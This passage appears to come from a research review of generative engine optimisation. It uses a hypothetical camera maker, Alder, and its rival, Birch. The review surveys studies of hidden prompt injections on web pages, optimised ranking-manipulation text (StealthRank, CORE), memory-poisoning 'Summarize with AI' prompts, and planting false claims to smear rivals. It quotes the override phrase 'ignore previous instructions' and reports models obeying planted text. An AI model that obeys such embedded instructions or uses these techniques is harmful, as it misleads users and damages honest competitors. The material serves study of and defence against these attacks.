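| Move the unchanged page to first place in the context | not tested | 0.87 | 2.77 |

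The last row is not quite a fair comparison, because anyone can add a summary to a page but no company can simply choose to be first in the context. The experiment measures the benefit of being first, but not how much work it takes to get there.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures used. Suppose an answer cites Alder's page second and has one sentence on it. After Alder adds quotations, the new answer still cites the page second but has three sentences on it. Alder's share of words has risen, but its citation rank hasn't changed. Citation rank is probably the better guide if Alder wants the engine to recommend its camera first, and share of words if it wants readers to learn about its battery test.

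They also argue that Aggarwal and colleagues' position-weighted scores show a general decrease. This looks like a misreading, because the weighted scores are slightly lower than the unweighted ones (27.2 against 27.8 for quotations), but both are far above their baselines (19.3 weighted and 19.5 unweighted).

The difference in measures probably isn't the whole explanation either. The two teams used different models and different questions, and GPT-4o mini may respond less to quotations than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results for statistics are the hardest to reconcile, because adding statistics raised a page's share by almost six points in one experiment but moved it down half a place on web questions in the other. Someone would have to apply both measures to the same answers to settle the matter.

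### When the rivals rewrite too

Most of these experiments change one page and leave its rivals alone. Puerto and colleagues also varied how many pages used the same method, from one of the ten pages in the context to all ten. The average gain for each page using the method fell steadily as more pages used it, and approached zero when all ten did.

This is partly arithmetic. If one page moves up two places, the others must move down a total of two, so when all ten pages adopt a method, their average gain must be about zero, however good the method is. In the experiment, the gain shrank gradually as more pages adopted the method, so a method keeps some of its value while only some competitors use it.

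An average change of zero can also include large gains and losses. When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages to cite more sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility, and the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. They see this as good news for small publishers, who can't match the links and reputation of large companies. But the top-ranked page was displaced without anyone attacking it, even though it had adopted the same method as its rivals.

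### What goes with citations on live engines

None of this matters unless the page reaches the model's context. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) tracked the whole path to citation on live engines. They sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about home internet in the United States and 55 about a niche kind of business software every day for 90 days, using the companies' APIs. They collected 158,099 answers containing 468,037 citations.

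People who sell GEO advice often recommend a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box, an author box, or schema markup, which labels a page's content for machines. In the home-internet data, pages with these features got more citations, 18.1% more in the case of FAQ blocks. But heavily cited websites use these features more, so this comparison mixes the effect of the features with that of the website's popularity. When Chen and Koudas compared pages of the same website, those with an FAQ block had 3.4% fewer citations, and neither page speed nor any of the four features made a significant difference. Pages with a summary box, the feature most similar to the method that worked best in *C-SEO Bench*, had 6.9% more citations, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

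Pages that more closely matched the questions people ask did have more citations. Among pages of the same website, one whose best-matching paragraph was a standard deviation closer in meaning to a question had 15.5% more citations, and a similar difference in the title was associated with 14.1% more.

Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. Chen and Koudas then sent the questions to ChatGPT again and recorded its searches and the pages they returned. How often a page appeared in the results, and how often it was among the top five, explained 32% of the variation. ChatGPT looked at 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, against 3.5% of those it ranked between 11th and 20th.

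There are three reasons for caution about the gap between 32% for retrieval and 2.8% for page features. ChatGPT cited only pages it had retrieved, so retrievals and citations must rise and fall together to some extent. Retrieval also depends on content, because ChatGPT ranks pages partly by how well their meaning matches its queries. And a feature that explains little of the variation between existing pages can still be worth changing on one of them. In the smaller business-software market, page features explained 10% and retrieval 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

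The results complicate Puerto and colleagues' conclusion that traditional SEO remains essential. For ChatGPT's own queries, 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. So were 93% of the pages Gemini cited, even though Gemini uses Google Search. Ranking first in Google may therefore do little to put a page first in the model's context. The benefit of coming first there also depends on the model. In a controlled test, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model cited it about equally often in every position. Chen and Koudas used small models, and Google's AI Overviews may behave differently.

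Rewriting a page can change only some of Alder's visibility. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Chen and Koudas also gave product profiles to the model behind ChatGPT and told it that the brand names had been assigned at random. The same profile reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and in 39% under another.

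### Letting a model search for the best rewrite

The hand-written instructions may have been poor. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) had a language model look for better ones. They turned Reddit posts into 13,746 detailed shopping requests and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, they rewrote one listing and had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank all ten before and after the rewrite.

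The researchers first had GPT-4.1 rewrite listings using fifteen hand-written instructions. Most of the instructions lowered the listings' rank. Rewriting a listing in the style of an advertisement lowered it by between 1.2 and 2.3 places, depending on the engine. In the next stage, GPT-4.1 also revised the instruction after each batch of rewrites, based on the resulting ranks. This improved results for 63 of the 75 combinations of starting instruction and engine. The fifteen instructions ended up much alike and called for factual, easily scanned text that uses a buyer's words.

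Much of that improvement came from undoing damage. The best revised instruction raised listings by about 0.3 places on average in a list of ten. When told in a single sentence to make the listing rank higher, GPT-5 raised it by 0.56 places and Claude by 0.57. A seller seems to gain more by switching to a better rewriting model than by optimising the instruction for an older one.

CORE, a newer method, adds a passage to a product description, checks how a model ranks the product and keeps revising the passage to improve the ranking. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with four other methods on live web pages. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product page: a template-generated original and five rewrites. The versions had identical specifications and almost identical prices. The researchers gave the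 page addresses to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking. CORE's version came first for 76.3% of the brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. Picking at random would give 16.7%.

These results warrant caution. Three of the researchers had also worked on CORE, and they tuned its text on ChatGPT's rankings before the final test. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the same texts without web access, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often preferred the original. Link order also affected the results. With equal prices, CORE's success rate on ChatGPT was 73.8% when its link came last and 93.8% when it came first. The rate was 46.3% when ChatGPT received only the address of the brand's main page and had to open the products from there. None of these tests required an engine to find the pages among the rest of the web.

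CORE's gains are also much larger than those in *E-GEO*, probably in part because the products in CORE were identical. When six pages differ only in wording, a slight preference for one wording can decide the whole ranking. Real cameras also differ in price and quality, so the same preference would affect their ranking less.

### Do models favour machine-written text?

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) had language models choose between two texts, such as product advertisements or abstracts of academic papers, and reported that they preferred machine-written ones. If this preference alone decided which pages AI answers cite, almost any AI rewrite would help.

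Newer results suggest that a seller can't rely on rewriting. In *E-GEO*, rewrites by GPT-4o mini lowered a listing's rank on all five engines, by 0.36 places on average, while rewrites by GPT-5 raised it on all five. In *C-SEO Bench*, every kind of rewrite by GPT-4o mini lowered retail products' rank somewhat when Haiku was the engine. Engines don't consistently favour their own model's rewrites either. With GPT-5 or Claude as the engine, the model's own rewrites gained the most, but with Gemini, DeepSeek or Llama, another model's did.

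These experiments tested a slightly different question, since they compared a rewrite with an existing listing and also told the rewriter how to change it. A preference for machine-written text could still exist but be outweighed by the effect of bad instructions. Either way, an AI rewrite can lower the rank of Alder's page.

### Better content or self-promotion

Adding statistics improves a page if they come from real measurements, but the rewriters in these experiments had not measured anything. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples, the rewriter credited a figure about Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. A model that only reads the page cannot tell whether that survey exists.

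Kong and colleagues checked the numbers in their rewritten descriptions against the product specifications. All 80 descriptions from the "add statistics" method contained unsupported figures, such as an 18% improvement in heat retention. The instruction allowed hypothetical data, but the unsupported figures make the method self-promotion at best and false advertising at worst. Only one of CORE's 80 descriptions contained such figures. CORE's gains are still self-promotion, because all six products were the same and the winning text gave buyers no reason to prefer one.

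Other changes clearly help the reader. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials in which a model read two product reviews that differed in one respect, and recorded which one it cited first. They replaced all brand names with invented ones. All six models strongly favoured a review if it was on topic, gave a price, was dated 2026 instead of 2019, or came first in the context. Technical specifications also helped in most models, while layout made little difference. The two-page design exaggerates these effects for the same reason as in the CORE test, but their direction is plausible.

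Buyers want to know prices and specifications, so adding a missing one improves the page. Putting a new date on a page whose facts are from 2019 misleads readers, yet the researchers, who work at the software company Sprinklr, list updating timestamps among the "quick wins" for marketers. Most of the models also preferred confident wording to hedged wording. The hedged versions were heavily hedged, with phrases like "might possibly", but if the preference extends to milder cases, Alder could lose a citation by honestly writing "about eight hours, less in the cold".

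Bagga and colleagues argue that the gains in their setting reflect genuine improvement. Their ranking prompt instructed the engines to mark down manipulative listings and name any that looked questionable. They tried fourteen manipulative styles, including fake awards and invented reviews, and the styles flagged most often tended to gain least. When an optimiser started from extreme superlatives, it moved towards neutral, factual prose. The engines flagged all of the original superlative listings but fewer than 8% of the rewritten ones. On GPT-5, the originals lost 4.14 places, while the rewritten listings gained 0.52.

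This is good evidence that crude boasting doesn't work against an engine with even a simple defence. It is weaker evidence that the rewrites improved the listings, because the same models ranked the listings and judged which were questionable, and a false claim need not sound like a boast. Three volunteers gave 100 rewrites from one optimised instruction an average of 91.1 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listing. So the rewriter mostly kept to the facts it had, and buyers got a clearer listing with no new information. Both the improvement and its effect on rank were modest.

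### Ranking oneself first

Alder can also leave its product page alone and publish a list of the ten best cameras, with its own at the top. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that ranked "best of" lists made up 35.7% of AI engines' citations to articles, guides and other informational pages, while a brand's own website received only 2.9% of citations. A list that puts Alder first without any testing is self-promotion, and it is also demotion if it makes false claims about the Birch.

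In 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried this with a made-up ranking, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which he published on his own website. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that about 20 minutes of work was enough to get ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to credit him with a talent for eating hot dogs. Scientific American's interview with him, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, describes the experiment as a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews.

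The topic made this easy. Gizmodo points out that Google's data show practically no searches for it, so nobody else had written a competing page. In the share model, a page without rivals gets the whole answer whatever its quality. The test is therefore a poor guide to "best camera", where an engine can choose from hundreds of reviews, and a better guide to narrow questions that few pages answer. Chen and Koudas's data support this. When ChatGPT cited another website's page that named a small software vendor, the odds that its answer named the vendor were almost 40 times as high. For well-known internet providers, the odds were about four times as high.

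In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network in China that sells this kind of coverage. They ordered two articles about a made-up company from a GEO agency, noted which accounts published them and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients. They found 1,985 accounts with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. On the video platform Bilibili, the median account they found had nine followers. Ranked lists and similar recommendation articles grew from 16% of the promotional articles there in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

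The researchers then asked nine AI assistants the kinds of questions these articles target. The network's accounts had written at least 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could open. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that named a client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a second round with eight of the assistants, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time.

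It is hard to tell from this how much the articles achieved. In the first round, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of other answers, but some clients also had independent coverage. How often the assistants named a client was unrelated to how many articles it had published. The category mattered far more: assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories and in at most 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. Perhaps the articles are worth paying for only in some markets.

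A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast from March 2026, which Tang and colleagues describe, gives better evidence of cause and effect. It showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. The product had no real customers or independent reviews that could explain the recommendation.

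## Hidden instructions and optimised text that steer a model's choice

Rewriting a page leaves the choice of camera to the model, but Alder can also try to control that choice. It can hide an instruction to the model in the page, or use software to search for wording that gets its camera ranked first. Both are self-promotion, since they tell buyers nothing new about the camera. A hidden instruction can also demote every rival at once, and adding a line of invisible text costs almost nothing.

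### Why a model can mistake a page for an order

A language model reads its context as one long sequence of text. The engine's operator supplies general instructions, the user adds a question, and the engine adds the retrieved pages. The engine usually marks where each part begins, but the marks are also text, and the model has learned to treat the parts differently only through training. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications mix the developer's instructions with other people's data and have no reliable way to keep them apart.

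An attacker can exploit this by making part of a page look as if the search results had ended and the operator's instructions had resumed. If the imitation works, the model treats the attacker's sentence as an instruction from the operator. Tiny type or white text on a white background hides the sentence from human visitors, but the engine still extracts it.

Text can also sway a model without ordering it to do anything. When a user asks for the best camera for beginners, the model has to judge from claims it mostly can't check. If Alder claims on its page that its camera is the best for beginners, the model may treat that as evidence. It is then doing what the user asked, so training it to ignore orders in web pages would not help.

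### The first tests on commercial engines

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) started this line of research with *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They put 50 dummy pages advertising invented cameras, books and news stories on their own domain, then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to look there and make a recommendation. They also tested plugins, external tools that a chatbot can call, with GPT-4 and Claude 3. Some pages contained a hidden instruction. In a typical one, the researchers wrote that the camera was the best and told the model to mention no other and not to reveal the message.

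All these systems date from early 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. The experiments are still useful for seeing what such text does to rivals, but the success rates don't apply to today's engines.

In the simplest test, Bing was choosing which of two comparable cameras to recommend. Without an attack, it always recommended both. When one camera's page contained a hidden instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. That camera's rate was already 100%, so the whole difference came from Bing recommending the other one less often. If the first camera stayed at 100%, the second fell to 40%.

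The experiment does not separate the displacement caused by the praise from the demotion caused by the order to mention no other camera.

Nestaas and his co-authors next had their invented cameras compete with models from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera in 34.0% of answers without a hidden instruction and 59.4% with one, which is close to the 57.9% for the real cameras. This self-promotion may also have displaced the real cameras, but the test doesn't show whether it did, because one answer can recommend several cameras and the researchers give only one rate for the real ones.

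The hidden text also worked better when its wording was close to the user's request. When the user asked for the best camera in nearly the same words as the hidden text, the attacker's camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time. With less similar wording, the figure was between 0% and 9%. This matches earlier work by Wan, Wallace and Klein, who found that language models favour sources that closely match the question.

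### One page that silences others

The clearest demotion came from pages that didn't advertise their own content. The researchers made up several news sites and hid an instruction on one page telling Bing to report only stories from another publisher, the fictitious Nachmittag Post. This worked at most 25% of the time, while direct attacks on Bing worked 95% to 100% of the time. Perplexity followed such outside instructions considerably more often.

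In 80% of the successful cases, Bing did not mention the page that contained the instruction. A reader would have seen a news summary from one publisher, with no way to find out why it came from that publisher. The attack worked most often when its page was the last one Bing read, so the attacker did not need to rank first. In a separate check of popular topics, half of Bing Copilot's searches brought in at least one page from below the top ten of the ordinary index.

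When the researchers tried to suppress a single news story rather than every other publisher, they succeeded about as often as when they promoted a product. They used a rival news item that called the story a hoax, and Bing tended to cite that item, which made the attack easy to trace. Demoting one target was no harder than promoting oneself in this setting, but the share model would still predict a smaller reward for it.

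Most of these tests have a weakness, because real users don't tell an engine to search a particular researcher's domain. Nestaas and colleagues therefore ran one test on an ordinary question about their own laboratory at ETH Zurich. In a footnote on the lab's GitHub page, they put an instruction to call that page the only reliable source and to ignore the lab's main website, which was the top search result. On Perplexity, GPT-4 Omni repeated the claim in all eight answers for which it had read the GitHub page, and never cited the main website. Claude 3 Opus repeated it in all seven of its answers. It cited the main website in five of them, but in four of those it falsely warned that the site could not be trusted.

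### When praise fails and accusations work

The plugin tests come closest to comparing praise with disparagement. The model chose among several news plugins by reading the descriptions their makers had written. Merely calling a plugin the best source of news gave it no advantage over plugins with plain descriptions. With more extreme descriptions, the model was up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin over a comparable competitor, and in some cases the plugin's selection rate rose from 0% to over 90%.

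The extreme description that the researchers published accuses the makers of all the other plugins of serious crimes. Demotion seems to have worked where praise had failed, but the praise was mild, and the description also ended by telling the model which plugin to use. A fair comparison would need equally extreme praise. The accusations also covered every competitor, so they avoided the usual drawback of attacking a single rival.

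### Four attackers at once

If one hidden instruction works, competitors have a reason to copy it. The researchers had Bing and Perplexity choose among four products and varied how many of the four pages contained an attack. The result was a prisoner's dilemma: a product gained by attacking however many rivals already did, but when several attacked, the engines recommended all the products less often than when none did.

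Everyone can lose because these engines could recommend several products or none, whereas in the basic share model four equal attackers would return to 25% each. Suppose an engine names all four cameras when nobody attacks. If each page then includes an instruction to name only its own camera, the engine can follow at most one of them, and the average recommendation rate falls from 100% to 25%. The rate falls further if the engine detects the attacks and recommends nothing. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks. In the model from earlier, the lost share goes to "no recommendation".

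The collective loss comes largely from the part of each instruction that demotes rivals. Praise alone would cause a smaller loss, because a model can rate all four cameras as good.

Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly with plugins. By default, it preferred a neutral plugin that collected news from many providers. One attacking plugin could override that preference, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral one or used no plugin at all.

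### Optimised text that reads naturally

A simple filter can detect hidden instructions by looking for invisible letters and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Earlier optimisers avoided such phrases by searching for strings of characters that raised a product in a model's ranking, but the strings were gibberish and easy to spot.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, set out to make such text look normal. Their method adds a passage to a product description and gives it a penalty score, called an energy, with three parts:

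$$E = 50\,E_{\text{rank}} + E_{\text{fluency}} + 5\,E_{\text{words}} .$$

The first part measures how far the passage is from getting the product ranked first. If $y$ is the passage and $z$ is an answer that begins with the product's name, then

$$E_{\text{rank}} = -\log p(z \mid y) ,$$

where $p(z \mid y)$ is the chance that the model gives that answer. When this chance rises from 1% to 50%, $E_{\text{rank}}$ falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The second part penalises unnatural language, and the third penalises telltale words such as "recommend" or "top choice".

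Software can't make a small adjustment to a word, so the method works with a table of numbers that gives every possible word a score at every position in the passage. It repeatedly moves these numbers in the direction that lowers the energy and adds a little random noise:

$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde{y}) + \epsilon .$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the table, $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The noise shrinks over time so that the search tries many wordings early and settles on one later. After 2,000 steps, the highest-scoring word at each position becomes the text.

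The researchers tested StealthRank on four small open models, from Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and DeepSeek, with lists of eight or ten products. The target product's average rank was between 1.5 and 2.5. Random placement would average 4.5 in a list of eight and 5.5 in a list of ten. Kumar and Lakkaraju's older gibberish method averaged between 3.5 and 5.8, so in its worst case it did no better than chance. A third method, in which a language model drafts and revises openly promotional text, beat StealthRank in two of the eight comparisons and tied in one.

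StealthRank's passages were far more natural than gibberish but less natural than the openly promotional texts, as measured by how predictable they were to a language model. Between 10% and 48% of them still contained a telltale word, compared with 50% to 76% of the promotional texts. The method requires access to a model's inner workings, which the makers of commercial engines don't provide. *GEO-Bench* (2026), which re-ran several such methods under the same conditions, notes that StealthRank's published code formats the input to Llama 3.1 in the style of the older Llama 2, so its passages may not be tuned to the model as people use it.

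### Optimising through trial and error

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced CORE, the method whose descriptions did so well in Kong and colleagues' test on the live web. CORE is designed for an attacker that can change only the text of its own product and see only the resulting ranking. One language model writes an argument for the ranking the attacker wants, and this goes into the product's description. An optimiser revises the argument while the target model's ranking is still too far from that goal.

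One readable version of the added text gives step-by-step reasoning that leads to the product, much as the model might. Another imitates a review by a customer who bought the product and compared it with others. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to the reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 responded more to the reviews. A third version, made of meaningless strings, worked less well and was easy to detect.

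The tests covered 15 product categories with 200 products each. For each product, the researchers collected ten Amazon search results and tried to promote the last one. Without CORE, that result never reached the top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order. With the best version of CORE, it reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%.

These rates are very high, and this time the products differed. But the optimiser could query the target model repeatedly, with the same rivals included, until it got the intended ranking. Alder can't do that for real buyers' questions. All four models are also several generations old, and newer ones may respond differently, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the later test.

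The harm to rivals here is mostly displacement, though a made-up customer can also demote a rival by inventing a fault in it. The researchers call their set-up a "threat model", the usual term for a description of an attacker, yet on a University of Illinois website they recommend CORE to people who want to influence a product's ranking. They present it as a way to help small businesses that engines overlook, but large companies can use it just as easily.

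### Changing how a model compares pages

A model that ranks documents may compare two at a time, pick the best from a small set or order a whole list. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked all three methods in two ways. In the first, text in a document replaces the task of judging relevance with that of finding the document that contains a certain marker. In the second, the model still judges relevance, but the text changes the criterion so that a document counts as relevant if it contains the marker.

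They added this text to passages that the model had initially judged less relevant to a search query. The table shows how often, for queries from a 2019 benchmark, the model then preferred the attacked passage in the comparison, chose it from the set or ranked it first in the list.

| Model | Two passages: new task | Two passages: new criterion | Small set: new task | Small set: new criterion | Whole list: new task | Whole list: new criterion |
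|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 27% | 72% | 62% | 20% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 45% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 95% | 92% | 97% | 52% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 59% | 100% |

Replacing the ranking task works less well on whole lists, probably because the model can find the marker and still have no instruction for ordering the remaining documents. Changing the ranking criterion leaves the procedure intact, and an attacker doesn't need to know which procedure the engine uses.

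The strongest models were mostly the easiest to mislead. Qian and co-authors attribute the weakness in general to models confusing a document's content with instructions and failing to prioritise the original instructions when the two conflict. A more capable model is better at following instructions, including ones it should ignore. The pattern has exceptions. In comparisons of two passages, for example, changing the criterion worked less often on Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model than on its 12-billion one.

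The attack text doesn't mention the competing passages, so they lose only because the winning passage displaces them. It is also the purest self-promotion in any of these experiments, because it adds nothing about the query to the winning passage.

### Hidden instructions on real websites

Companies have started to use such methods. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which open the user's own AI assistant with the prompt already filled in. Each prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

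Many assistants keep notes about their users between conversations. If Alder's button works, someone who clicks it in January may get an answer that favours Alder when they ask about cameras in June. The saved instruction affects only that person's answers, but Alder can benefit without appearing in the search results.

Every prompt Microsoft published praises its sender, and none disparages a competitor. The senders were all real businesses, including a security company, and some had used free software that its makers advertise as a way to grow through AI. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the buttons or how often the assistants complied. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. The findings show that companies are trying this, but not how much they gain from it.

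Khodayari and colleagues looked for hidden instructions on a much larger scale. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for thousands of known phrases, added results from two services that scan internet servers, and checked the matches by hand. They found 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The archive had about eight affected pages per million. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to visitors. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, two thirds already contained an instruction then.

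Most of the instructions had nothing to do with competition. Website owners wanted to disrupt AI programs that copy their pages, forbid the reuse of their text or find out whether a visitor was a machine. Only 1,521, about a tenth, were meant to influence a reputation. These were written to promote products, demand citations or request only positive reviews, and 48 were written to promote job candidates.

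One of the most common texts demotes rivals by declaring its page the authoritative source on a topic and telling the model to trust no other. It makes up more than a third of the reputation instructions, but all 541 copies come from a single website. Few websites try to exclude every other source.

The search could miss many instructions, including those in other languages, those with unfamiliar phrasing and those shown only to AI programs. It would also miss text like CORE's, which contains no instruction. Google scanned the same public archive in 2026 and found instructions on websites that told assistants to promote the site's business over others, including one elaborate prompt that SEO software had apparently generated. It judged most of what it found unsophisticated. Google also reported a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, but by "malicious"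 it meant attempts to steal data or destroy files, so the figure is not evidence that promotional instructions are spreading.

The security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks, describes two cases that are worse for users than a biased product recommendation. In one, hidden text promoted a fraudulent copy of a well-known betting website. In the other, a business told models to produce only positive reviews and suppress all negative feedback. This tactic protects the business's own score by removing criticism, but doesn't affect a competitor's score.

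### How well current models resist

Newer models seem to ignore most of the crude instructions on real websites. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The two closed models followed the hidden instruction in 5 of 800 attempts, or 0.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of attempts overall, and in 8% when they received the page as plain text.

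Hidden instructions are riskier when an engine strips out a page's code and gives the model only plain text. The code shows that a sentence is white on white or sits in a comment, and without it the sentence looks like ordinary text. Across all the models, the instructions worked in 3.9% of plain-text attempts and 1.1% of attempts with the code. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction and still followed it.

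Here the small models were the most vulnerable, the opposite of what Qian and colleagues found. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Many of those on real websites demand something absurd, such as random numbers in place of a summary, and a good model can detect that this isn't what the user wants. Qian and colleagues wrote theirs for ranking, so following them still produced something that looked like a ranking. The models also differed, and no experiment has yet tested both kinds of instruction on the same models.

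*Hidden in Memory* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested whether leading models act on a hidden goal planted in their context. On average, they did so in 35.8% of cases, and much more often when the goal was close to the user's request. GPT-5.5, one of the more resistant models, still acted on the goal in 54.0% of the close cases. An order to recommend Alder to someone buying a camera is about as close to the request as a goal can be.

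The same experiment also compared promotion with attack, which is rare. Models acted on goals that promoted a product or brand in 41.5% of cases and on goals that smeared a competitor in 33.8%. The difference is moderate, and the two sets of goals may have differed in other ways, but it gives Alder another reason, besides the share model, to plant praise for itself before complaints about Birch.

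Text that looks like ordinary content can still steer even the most recent models. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) gave models nine normal documents and one that an optimiser had rewritten, using seven methods. Depending on the defence in place, GPT-5.5 used the rewritten document as a source in 5% to 45% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 6% to 53%. These rates somewhat overstate the effect of the rewriting, since a model might have cited the original document too. The wide range shows that the outcome depends heavily on the operator's defences as well as the model.

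Planted instructions can also backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to recommend wireless earbuds from 40 documents, some of which contained a planted instruction. Models with safety training suppressed the brand that the instruction was meant to help. This helps an honest engine by deterring cheating, but a company could also use it against a rival, since the model can't identify who wrote the instruction. If Alder gets a clumsy order to recommend the Birch onto a page about the Birch, for instance in a customer comment, the model may demote the Birch.

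## Damaging a rival through planted claims, reviews and false complaints

A hidden instruction on Alder's page works only while an engine reads that page, and it is easily traced to Alder. Alder can also harm Birch through forums, review sites and complaint forms that other people run, and that damage stays with Birch even when no engine is reading Alder's page. The table lists five ways to do this.

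| Attack | What the system sees | What Birch can lose | What Alder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims on forums and websites | One more source about the Birch | Praise or a recommendation in AI answers | A few minutes per post, or a small fee to an agency |
| Fake one-star reviews | A lower average rating | Rank on shopping and review sites, and buyers | Accounts, and sometimes proof of purchase |
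| False copyright notices | A formal legal complaint | The page's place in the index until someone restores it | A web form and a willingness to lie on it |
| Mass reports, or fake praise in Birch's name | Signs that Birch broke the rules | Its listing or account | Many accounts |
| Spam links to Birch's website | Links that Birch seems to have bought | Search rank, if the engine punishes such links | A cheap bulk order |

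### A false reputation for an invented man

In *Negative GEO experiment*, Sissons describes a test of the first method by the marketing agency Reboot Online, where he is search director. The agency invented a man called Fred Brazeal and checked that neither Google nor the main AI models had any information about him. It then published false profiles on ten established third-party websites, which accused him of manipulative marketing and mentioned legal action and a whistleblower. The agency used a tracking tool to ask 11 models the same questions about him several times a day.

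After several weeks, two of the 11 AI systems cited the websites. Perplexity repeated the accusations with mild hedges such as "is reported as". ChatGPT also mentioned them but added that no reliable outlet supported them. The other nine never mentioned Brazeal or the planted pages during the months that the agency monitored them.

Reboot Online sells GEO services, including placement in the authoritative media that Sissons recommends as protection. He doesn't report how often the accusations appeared. The agency also didn't plant a favourable profile for comparison, so the test can't show whether the models discounted accusations in particular or anything from little-known websites.

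Brazeal was also an easy victim because no other page contradicted the accusations. Only two models mentioned them, which suggests that most engines either didn't find the pages or rejected them as sources. ChatGPT's cautious version could still hurt a real business. Someone choosing between two small camera shops may avoid the one with "unverified allegations" without looking further.

### Where a planted post has to appear

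Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger test on the live web. They first asked ten AI search platforms 120 questions to find which websites each cites most. Between six and ten of each platform's ten most-cited websites accepted posts from ordinary users. The researchers then opened accounts on nine such sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu, and published an article on each of three topics. The topics were a made-up concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a made-up keyboard, and the much-discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained invented names or figures so the researchers could recognise them in an answer.

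Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles on the made-up concept within a week. The table's percentages cover only the platforms that cited an article on the topic, starting on the day each first did so.

| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Made-up keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
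| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Across all 1,004 answers from that week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. The second figure matters more to an attacker, because a link to a page accusing Birch does little harm if the answer omits the accusation.

The website mattered more than the number of posts. Liu and his co-authors wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on a frequently cited site and the other on a rarely cited one. In every pair, the first citation or repeated detail came from the frequently cited site. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to get a result, and a self-hosted blog had none after 40. On Sohu, a topic with 20 posts received about five times as many citations as a topic with one. Each post count was tested on a different made-up topic, so the topics may explain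 some of that difference.

Posting is also cheap. The researchers paid a Chinese GEO agency $14 to promote an invented research topic, and it published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase on a subject nobody else had written about, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

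The researchers deleted all their articles after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing the ones about the made-up concept until the experiment ended four days later. So if Birch persuades a forum to delete a false post, some AI answers may still repeat it for a while.

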